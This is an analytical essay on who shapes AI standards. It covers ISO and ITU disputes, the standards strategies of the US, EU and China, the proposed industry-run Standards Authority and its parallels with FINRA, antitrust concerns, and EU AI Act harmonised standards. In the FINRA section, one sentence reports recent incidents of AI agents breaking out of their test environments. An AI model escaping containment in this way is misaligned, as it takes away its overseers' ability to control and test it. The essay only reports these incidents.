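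If fit matters for AI standards too, European countries should have more influence at ISO than their AI industries alone would suggest. China could also do well, because government agencies there organise the companies that draft standards. American firms should do worse at ISO than their technical lead suggests, which gives them more reason to work through consortia or publish their own specifications. Singapore's success in starting a project on testing generative AI is more consistent with this account than with Krasner's, though one unfinished draft is not much evidence. If Krasner is right, ISO's texts will matter less than the practices of the states with the biggest markets and the most advanced developers. The survey can't settle which account is right for AI, because it is 25 years old and none of the five industries it covered was software.

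### China's wireless standard

China has tried to use its large market to establish a standard of its own. In 2003 it announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to support WAPI (Wireless Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), a Chinese security standard for wireless networks. According to slides by Ellinger (2006), foreign companies would have had to partner with one of 11 Chinese firms. China postponed the policy after the US State Department objected.

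China then submitted WAPI to ISO, whose members voted on it in early 2006 alongside 802.11i, a rival standard from IEEE. InformationWeek reported that 22% of ISO's members supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i. CERNET, China's education and research network, gave the result as 8 votes against 24. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* put WAPI's support at 8 of 25 members, or 32%. The reports evidently counted different groups of members, but WAPI lost heavily in all of them.

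The two sides gave different reasons for the result. Some ISO members wrote that China had developed WAPI through a relatively closed process. According to Tech Monitor, an IEEE document sent to voters said that WAPI's backers had refused to consider anything but full approval of their text, and that Chinese regulators had walked out of a meeting in Germany in February 2005. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports that the Chinese group behind WAPI claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that IEEE had misled ISO's members. In Softpedia's *China Accuses IEEE of Conspiracy Against WAPI*, a Chinese telecommunications expert blamed Intel's dominance of the market.

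The Chinese expert's explanation is close to Krasner's, with the established American technology as the first mover. But if the IEEE document is accurate, the defeat also supports Büthe and Mattli, because ISO's procedures favour those who help shape a shared draft over those who arrive with a finished text. The vote therefore does not decide between the two accounts, but it shows that a large home market may not be enough to move other countries off a standard they already use. A large market can still keep a rejected standard in use at home. Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reported that China said it would continue to use WAPI domestically, and 22 companies, including Lenovo and Huawei, formed a group to promote it.

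### Facial recognition at the ITU

Governments have more direct control at the ITU, where member states have the final say on standards. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked documents in which ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, a master's thesis (Tripathi, 2025), describes two of the proposals. One set out how video systems should detect faces and classify them by attributes including ethnicity and skin colour. The other was for street lamps with surveillance cameras, and matched products that its sponsors, ZTE and China Mobile, already sold.

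The choice of the ITU as the venue is the best evidence here for the power-based view. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* says that European and North American companies are heavily involved in the IETF, IEEE and 3GPP, a partnership that writes standards for mobile networks. The ITU offered China a better chance of influence. It has 193 member states, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* says that developing countries are more likely than others to adopt its standards as policy. An approved standard could have helped Chinese companies sell cameras in countries that had taken little part in writing it.

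Human rights campaigners objected that the proposals read more like policy recommendations than technical standards, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). The objection matters because a specification with a field for ethnicity makes it easier for a buyer to sort people by ethnicity, even if the text doesn't require it.

It is less clear that China got what it wanted. Tripathi describes resistance from the United States and European governments but infers some of it, writing for example that they "likely" filed comments, and leaves open whether they blocked the proposals or only weakened them. Tripathi also reports that in 2020 the ITU rejected New IP, another Chinese proposal, which would have redesigned the internet's basic protocols. The ITU's secretary-general at the time was Chinese, so holding the top post was evidently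 not enough to get a proposal past the member states.

### When engineers cooperate and governments do not

Rivalry between states does not extend to every committee. According to von Ingersleben-Seip's *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023), technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations, but governments are much less willing to work together on global ethical standards for AI in international organisations. She attributes the difference to who the members are, what issues they work on, and what "game" they are playing, in the game-theory sense.

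This would explain why Krasner's account and Keohane's can both seem right about AI. Engineers choosing a vocabulary may be playing something close to a pure coordination game. Governments discussing surveillance or fairness have strong preferences about the terms, and some would rather have no agreement than a bad one.

Von Ingersleben-Seip calls her empirical analysis preliminary. It compares experts working on technical questions with governments working on ethical ones, so the comparison alone cannot show whether the people or the subject makes the difference. The facial-recognition proposals suggest that the subject matters a good deal, since companies had submitted them in technical form and they still led to a dispute about values. Many AI standards involve both technical and ethical questions. A standard for testing bias, for example, needs a statistical measure, but somebody also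 has to decide which differences between groups are unfair.

### Three governments and their strategies

The United States, the EU and China all say they want international standards based on consensus, but their official strategies differ in how much of the work they give to the state. The summaries here come from *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024), an account of the three strategies by Kerry, a former acting US Secretary of Commerce.

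The United States describes its standards system as led by industry, with the government as a convenor and one participant among others. In its strategy for AI and other emerging technologies, it promises more research funding, more American participation in international bodies and closer work with allies. It makes an exception to industry leadership for security, where it calls the federal government "uniquely suited to lead".

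The **European Union** also relies on voluntary standards, but the European Commission can request the ones it needs to support its laws. In its 2022 strategy, the Commission sought a larger role in international bodies and wider powers to write its own specifications when it found the requested standards inadequate.

China's State Council published its standards strategy in 2021. It calls for greater use of international standards, more participation in the bodies that write them, and partnerships through the Belt and Road Initiative and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Companies do most of the drafting, under government direction and the "comprehensive leadership" of the Communist Party. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 refers to standards "based on broad consensus".

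Kerry thinks Western governments should not be too alarmed by China. People who had served on committees with Chinese delegates told him that the delegates were often constructive, and that attempts to game the system had mostly failed because the process weeded out weak proposals. He worries more that the United States and the EU will increase government control over a system that has served them well, and damage it as a result. Most of his informants were insiders in that system, so one would expect them to think well of it.

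By late 2026 the EU had its first harmonised standard under the AI Act, China was claiming a leading role in drafting basic AI standards, and NIST had added an initiative on AI agents to its standards work. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, a 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press, still contrasts market-led development in America with regulation in Europe and China's aggressive participation in standards bodies. It suggests that these rival models may come to compete mainly through standards as formal global agreements get harder to negotiate.

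### Who holds the posts and who is missing

Leadership posts are one way to measure influence, because the people who run a committee help set its agenda. Kerry reports that EU member states hold a majority of the secretariat positions in ISO and IEC. In 2010, Büthe and Mattli found that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supplied the great majority of committee chairs and secretariats. SC 42 fits this pattern, since its chair and committee manager are American. So the long-established industrial countries are still ahead, despite the attention China receives.

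These figures measure the opportunity to shape standards more than success in doing so. Roberts and Ziosi point out that there is very little public data on who proposes standards and helps draft them, so it is hard to check how often the holders of these posts get the standards they want.

Roughly 120 of the ITU's 193 member states have no formal role in SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards. The committee extends well beyond rich states, with Egypt, Brazil and India among its members, but its members and observers together come from only 70 countries.

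Membership can also be partial. In January 2010, Büthe and Mattli counted 57 full members of IEC and 83 affiliates, mostly developing or very small countries that paid little or nothing and had fewer rights. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) finds that many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to take part, as do civil society groups and small firms, while large technology companies can assign staff to the work. Standards can therefore favor strong states even when those states do not conspire, because a country that cannot spare an engineer cannot object when a format suits it badly.

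The strongest states can also choose to write standards in a smaller group. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that might write standards for the most advanced AI: the governments that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, a group built around the United States and China, and a globally inclusive one like SC 42. It rates the Seoul group high on speed of response and expertise but low on legitimacy. If the strongest states care most about speed, other countries may not see the rules until they are finished.

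### When a standard binds the strong

A common reply to Krasner is that even an unequal standard restrains strong states once others have built on it. The format game shows when this should happen. Suppose both governments use A, and the stronger one now wants to switch to a new format, C, which would give it 6 and the weaker government 1. As before, the stronger government's companies earn 3 at home if the formats do not match.

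If replacing A lowers the weaker government's payoff by 0.5, it will follow the stronger government, because it keeps 0.5 instead of getting nothing. If its companies have built so much on A that replacing it would lower the payoff by 2, it will stay with A. The stronger government then gets 3 by leaving and 5 by staying, so it stays too. This protection comes from the weaker government's investment in A and involves no court or inspector. It fails if the stronger government controls changes to A, because that government can then rewrite A instead of leaving it.

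There is some evidence that this happens. Büthe and Mattli report that American firms came under pressure to follow ISO and IEC standards because developing countries, including India and Brazil, increasingly based their regulations on them. Otherwise, the firms would have lost access to fast-growing markets. But India and Brazil are large, and the same decision by a small country would have worried these firms much less.

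Trade rules are another restraint, but they can be slow to work. In 1986 a Japanese safety association adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. The association had kept foreign manufacturers out of the committee. American and European governments began a dispute under the trade rules of the time, and the association withdrew the standard, but only after that winter's sales season was effectively over. Japan had to give way despite its powerful economy, but the governments opposing it were at least as powerful.

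The communications regimes Krasner studied had many users, but their principles and rules still changed when national power shifted. Investment by other countries can delay such changes and make them harder for strong states to achieve, but it seems unlikely to prevent them for good.

In AI, this restraint is probably still weak, because few organisations have built much on the formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described low adoption, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. AI companies also need relatively little technical compatibility with one another, so using different standards more often means testing twice than being left with nothing. Carmakers test twice because American and European regulators use different crash-test dummies. A large AI developer can afford duplicate testing more easily than a small one.

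## The case for industry-written standards

The case for industry-written standards starts with the fact that many of the people who understand the most advanced AI models work for the companies that build them. A government can't write good tests for these models without employing such people. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning such a body.

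### What developers can offer

A test of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, can easily understate what a model can do. The tester has to decide which tools the model gets, how to prompt it and how long it may work, and a bad choice on any of these can make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists such choices among the things testers should disclose. Developers have the most practice making these choices, because they work with their models every day.

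Developers also see problems first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An outsider who receives only the finished model will miss some of them. The institute has three years of experience with frontier models (the most capable ones), yet it says it wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort, not to mandate requirements.

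Formal standards are also slow to develop. ISO normally takes 18 to 36 months to produce one, while Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter at first and replacing any that have become too easy. At that rate, the tests could be revised 6 to 12 times before ISO finished one standard. This comparison somewhat overstates industry's advantage, because an ISO standard usually describes a method of testing, which can outlast any one set of questions.

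Testing is also expensive. If a model makes ten one-hour attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, it has to run for 10,000 hours. Hassabis argues that industry would have to provide most of the money for large-scale testing and for salaries that attract the best engineers.

The public alternative in the United States has been unstable. The government's testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the Trump administration had replaced its original choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that rules out people from the leading developers has far fewer experts to choose from.

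None of this shows that companies must have the final say. A public body could charge developers fees, hire engineers at market salaries, consult the companies and revise its tests every quarter. The industry's best answer is that no American agency does all this today and Congress could take years to create one. That is a good reason to start with an industry body, but it gets weaker the longer the government has had to build its own.

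### The Hassabis proposal

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind when he published his essay. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

His testing body would first choose benchmarks and the scores that mark a model as "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would voluntarily share them with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could also apply to foreign and open models. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

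The words "up to" set a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model the day before release and still comply. Kahn gives the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger commitment.

Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the body's board made that decision and companies dominated the board, the companies could delay the compulsory stage indefinitely. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he describes a board with an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Industry, government and open-source projects would also have seats. Much would then depend on who appointed the independent members, which Hassabis does not specify in either the essay or the interview.

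Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a stronger approach, with a federal agency like the one for aviation that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release.

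If the tests became compulsory, they could spread well beyond the United States. Kahn compares the body to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions on medicines many other countries' regulators rely on. This would fit Krasner's account well, since American companies would pay for most of the testing and the results would spread because the American market is so large. But Kahn points out that a government could still build a dangerous model for its own military, because it would not need to sell the model in America.

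### From public oversight to a private authority

On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

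The companies at first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's explanation that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The lack of a federal regulator may therefore reflect Washington's indecision more than the companies' wishes. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Stan's outlet had not independently verified it.

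The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a tentative name, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers had not been set out by late September. A news aggregator claimed in October that the authority had launched, but that claim is unreliable without an announcement from the companies or the authority itself, so it is safer to treat the authority as a plan.

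These tasks would matter even without formal powers. A reporting standard determines which incidents other developers hear about, and a certificate can determine which auditors get work. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed September's White House accord have agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, so demand for auditors is likely to grow.

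AI developers had already set up their own non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work on AI safety. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* describes an operating board of representatives from member companies and an advisory board drawn from a wider group. The Standards Authority would go further than the Forum if it decided who is fit to check its members' work.

### How close is this to FINRA?

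FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that it is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI plans resemble FINRA more in their funding than in their authority.

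| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None at first; a legal requirement could follow | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary at first | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by choice |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
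| Public regulator above it | SEC | Federal oversight | None |

A broker that dislikes one of FINRA's rules cannot leave FINRA without losing the legal right to do most of its business. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, so neither FINRA nor its members have final authority over them.

Members of the Standards Authority could leave at any time. If a new safety rule would cost a company $50 million and leaving would cost it $20 million in lost trust, the company would leave. To keep its members, the authority could adopt only rules that cost each of them less than leaving would. Public alarm raises that limit by making it more expensive to leave, and recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments have probably raised it. Having few members would also weaken the authority. If three members paid equal shares, expelling one would cut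 its income by a third.

FINRA has had trouble enforcing its rules even with legal powers. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. For example, if full compliance costs $10 million a year and a broker that cuts corners has a one-in-four chance of a $12 million fine, it pays $3 million a year in fines on average and saves $7 million.

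Kahn also reports a finding by SLCG Economic Consulting that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so. The label warns investors about high-risk brokers, and SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it may be inclined to find fault with brokers, but the number of firms FINRA labelled does not depend on SLCG's judgement.

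An AI authority would have an easier job than FINRA in one respect, because it would only have to watch a handful of developers. Still, FINRA's record suggests that this kind of regulator needs at least the powers missing from the AI plans, and even those may not be enough.

### From standards to assessments

Even with a good standard, someone must decide what counts as evidence that a company has followed it. OpenAI says it helped found the Appia Foundation to address this problem. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, hosts Appia. OpenAI's announcement does not name any other members.

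Appia plans to write specifications that translate international standards and established frameworks into criteria an assessor can check. If a standard requires developers to test "adequately" for misuse before release, a specification might require the exact version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the score it needed. Two assessors who follow the same criteria should usually reach the same result, and a regulator in another country would know what that result means.

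The specifications are also meant to be modular, so that evidence about a model, the infrastructure it runs on and an application that uses it can be combined even when it comes from different organisations. This could save a lot of money. Suppose 100 companies build applications on one model, and it costs $500,000 to assess the model and $20,000 to assess each application. The total is $52 million if every company pays for both assessments, but $2.5 million if they all reuse one assessment of the model. But any mistake in that shared assessment affects all 100 applications.

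Whoever writes the criteria also gains considerable power. Singapore's draft guidance sets no minimum number of prompts. If Appia set a minimum of 500 and most assessors used Appia's specification, 500 would in effect become the rule without a vote by any national standards body.

OpenAI may also be able to influence the underlying standards. It now says it participates in SC 42, although Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees named it among the companies that largely stayed away from the formal committees.

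The US government supports industry-written standards more directly in its work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards for secure agents that can work with one another. NIST can bring companies together, do research and suggest early text, but it leaves most of the writing to others, in line with the American strategy of treating government as a convenor.

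### The cartel charge and antitrust law

Two days before OpenAI's statement, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, published a blog post about safety rules. He had recently accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Express Tribune quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails. In his view, the disagreement is about who drafts them, who can take part and whom they protect. His worry is reasonable because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model clears it, as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

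Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this objection. Any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a model that meets the criteria, and the board would include open-source representatives. But a company whose models do not meet the criteria might not have a say in tests it may later have to pass.

Cohere evidently does not object to common standards in principle. In November it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

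American antitrust law raises a similar worry. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade, and in September Amodei asked for a waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or keeping competitors out. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

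The courts may have to consider the question too. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies agreed to slow AI development. Stan notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

The legal risk depends largely on what the companies would do together, and accounts of their request differ. Fladgate describes a narrow waiver for work on safety standards, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Sharing a warning about a security flaw should be easy to defend. A common test is riskier because it could keep a rival's product off the market, and an agreement to release models later is riskier still because it directly limits what customers can buy.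 Hassabis wants the body he proposes to be able to coordinate a slowdown if necessary, but it would probably face less legal risk if it only wrote and ran tests and left decisions about pace to the government.

Some people think that safety work does not need a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Lawyer Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

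Companies have little official guidance on how far they can collaborate with competitors. According to aicentral, the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on this in December 2024, and the agencies had still not replaced them after a public consultation closed in May 2026. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. As Bloomberg describes it, the bill would help companies share warnings but would not protect a joint slowdown.

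### Tests that companies set themselves

Companies that help write a test know what is in it. They can train a model on similar questions until it passes, without making it any safer in other situations. Researchers call this overfitting. The companies could also argue against including tests that their own models would fail.

Hassabis recognises the problem of overfitting. The standards body he proposes would start with tests developed in consultation with the frontier developers, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret from the companies. But outsiders cannot judge a test they are not allowed to see. The body could reduce this problem by publishing its methods and retired questions while keeping the current questions secret.

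Fladgate reports that Musk has suggested another solution, in which competing developers would test one another's models before release. Rivals have a strong incentive to look for faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them, and they would see each other's products early.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the standards. He also wants a clear plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. The Standards Authority's plan to certify outside auditors partly meets the first demand. But auditors may hesitate to report failures if they need the authority's certificate to get work and the companies they audit control the authority. A public accreditor, or one that no developer funds, would be safer.

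### Costs for smaller developers

If a full assessment before release costs $5 million, that is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 25% for a start-up that earns $20 million.

Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier threshold, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would help, but it leaves the body with a hard choice about whether to raise the threshold as the best models improve. If the body raises it, most start-ups will stay exempt, but so will models as capable as the ones that caused alarm a year earlier, though they can still do as much harm. If it doesn't, more small developers will cross the threshold every year.

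The leading developers have a stake in this choice. They will have to pay for testing either way, but a fixed threshold would also make the companies catching up with them pay for it. A fixed threshold may still be the right one for safety, so it would be better if people without a stake in the outcome set it. If contributions to the body rose with revenue, large developers would pay for the testing of small ones, and crossing the threshold would be much less of a burden.

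### What outsiders could influence

Outsiders can advise the Frontier Model Forum through its advisory board, but representatives of member companies oversee it. Hassabis's proposed body would give outsiders more power. As board members, they could help choose what to test and approve the finished drafts. They would have less influence over the first drafts, because the body would develop its early tests in consultation with the companies.

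It is hard to say how the Standards Authority would compare. Members of its working group have been considering candidates for chief executive, according to Stan, so some important decisions may come before outsiders have a formal role. Outside auditors would help check compliance, but on the authority's terms. The reports do not make clear who else may join, who would approve a test or who could change it later.

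OpenAI describes Appia's specifications as open but doesn't explain in what sense. If anyone can read and use them for free, a small auditing firm will find it cheaper to offer assessments. But the firm will gain little influence over the criteria unless it can also help draft them or help approve new versions.

Outsiders have their best chance to influence NIST's agent initiative early on, while NIST is still deciding which problems deserve attention. NIST cannot make companies adopt the results.

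None of these bodies can turn its own text into law. A legislature or regulator that had no part in the drafting could still refuse to rely on a test until independent experts have checked it or its owners have agreed to share control over changes to it. These conditions would be easiest to impose early, before developers and auditors build their procedures around the text.

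## The case for public control of AI standards

A regulator exercises public control over an outside standard when it insists on checking the text before relying on it. Under EU law, a committee's AI standard gives companies a legal benefit only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, has accepted it.

The argument for public control is that some standards determine how much harm is acceptable and who suffers it. Any system that sorts job applications will make mistakes, and somebody has to decide how many qualified people it may turn away. Those people have no seat on the standards committee and cannot vote its members out. Engineers can work out how to count the mistakes, but supporters of public control think an authority that answers to voters and courts should set the limit. The argument is much weaker for file formats, where a bad choice mostly wastes money.

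The EU's AI Act is the fullest test of this view. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* notes that harmonised standards previously covered product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. Under the AI Act, companies will for the first time use these standards to show that they respect fundamental rights.

### From a legal duty to a presumption

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. It states these duties in general terms. Articles 9 to 15 cover matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and Article 17 covers quality management.

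The Commission then sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced one from May 2023. In it, the Commission lists ten subjects and asks for test methods and objectively verifiable criteria where these apply. It also tells CEN and CENELEC not to base their texts on ISO or IEC standards unless these are compatible with the Act. The two organisations can refuse a request, but they accepted the first one.

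JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the text. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex matches each requirement to the part of the law it supports. National bodies then collect public comments and vote, much as they do at ISO.

The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. Public authorities have the burden of proving otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets the requirements.

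The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. EN 18286, the quality management standard, covers Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A company could therefore follow it and still sell a system that breaches the accuracy duty in Article 15.

### How many mistakes are acceptable?

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Accuracy is the sixth subject in the Commission's request, and JTC 21 deals with it in a draft called prEN 18229-2. According to Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, that draft was still confidential in January 2026. An invented clause for a system that sorts job applications can show what the committee has to decide:

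> The provider shall measure the miss rate on test data that represent the intended users. The miss rate shall not exceed 10%.

The miss rate here is the share of qualified applicants a system rejects. Suppose two systems each sort 1,000 applications, 200 of them from qualified people.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants rejected | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 20 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
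| Correct decisions overall | 90% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 10% |

An employer that wants to save interview time may prefer A, while a qualified applicant would prefer B. If the clause had required 90% correct decisions instead, both would pass. Even a system that rejected everyone would be right 80% of the time. The choice of measure therefore favours one side even before the required percentage is debated.

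The clause also doesn't limit the miss rate for each group. Suppose 150 of the 200 qualified applicants are under age 50 and the rest are older. System B could reject 5 of the younger applicants (3%) and 15 of the older ones (30%) and still comply, because its overall miss rate would be 10%.

A test on 200 qualified people is also subject to chance. Its 20 misses are consistent with a true miss rate of about 7% to 15%, using a 95% confidence interval. B passes if the limit applies to the measured rate, but fails if the provider has to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 10%. The committee therefore has to decide whether applicants or the provider should bear the risk of a lucky test result.

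JTC 21 might not set a numerical limit. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for AI in general cannot set limits that make sense in every sector, since a miss rate tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the tests and separate documents for each sector to set the limits. Without a sector document, the clause might only require providers to choose an appropriate limit and record their reasons.

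In that case, the committee would have left the provider to decide what the statute's word "appropriate" means. Providers of most high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so the same company could choose the limit and check whether it had met it. Written reasons would still help, because an authority could read and challenge them.

JTC 21 had a dispute over the meaning of "risk". ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, treats it as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could weigh harm to applicants against its own profit. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the definition at ISO and IEC until JTC 21 had to apply it under the Act. The Commission agreed that the definition did not fit the Act. This is good evidence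 for public control, because a legal duty exposed a value choice that the international committee had apparently treated as routine.

### Who takes part in JTC 21

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that it had identified 143 participants in JTC 21. It found most of them by searching LinkedIn for people who said they worked on the committee or whom others described as members, and a few through other online sources.

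| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

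The count is incomplete because it relies on what people chose to post, and the Commission said at the time that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39% to 68% of them, depending on who the missing 57 were. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, now put the committee at over 1,000 experts, so the old percentages may no longer hold.

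CEN-CENELEC itself stresses that its process is accessible. Its *Standards in support of AI Act*, a set of slides for EU governments, notes that anyone may comment on the drafts during public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that another 16 organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, have partner or liaison status.

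Both accounts can be true, since a committee can admit consumer groups and still have a corporate majority. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants that would show the exact split, and their code of conduct forbids people at meetings from revealing who else was there. But the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was in the majority. It defended this by saying that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and added that civil society had more experts working on AI standards than in other areas of product safety.

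Industry also supplied more than half the members on the published lists of the national committees in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, whose delegations vote in JTC 21. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. As at ISO, a multinational can join several national committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Civil society groups with official EU recognition can speak in JTC 21 but have no vote.

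Headcounts may understate the advantage of large companies. An officer on one national committee said about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Firms that can pay someone to work on standards full time are more likely to have an employee among those five.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked the European Commission how it reviews AI standards and how transparent and inclusive the process is. On 27 November, she announced that she wanted more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to act.

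### How the Commission controls standards bodies

Once CEN and CENELEC accept a request, the Commission has no formal right to interfere with their procedures or the content of their drafts. But Hennessy and Mügge find that it has many ways to influence them. They studied more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people off the record.

EU law gives CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI the exclusive role of writing harmonised standards, and legislators could take that role away. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all stakeholders. An amendment to the law that year reserved decisions on standards requested by the Commission for national standards bodies, and ETSI changed its rules. The Commission also gave ETSI only a secondary role in its work on AI.

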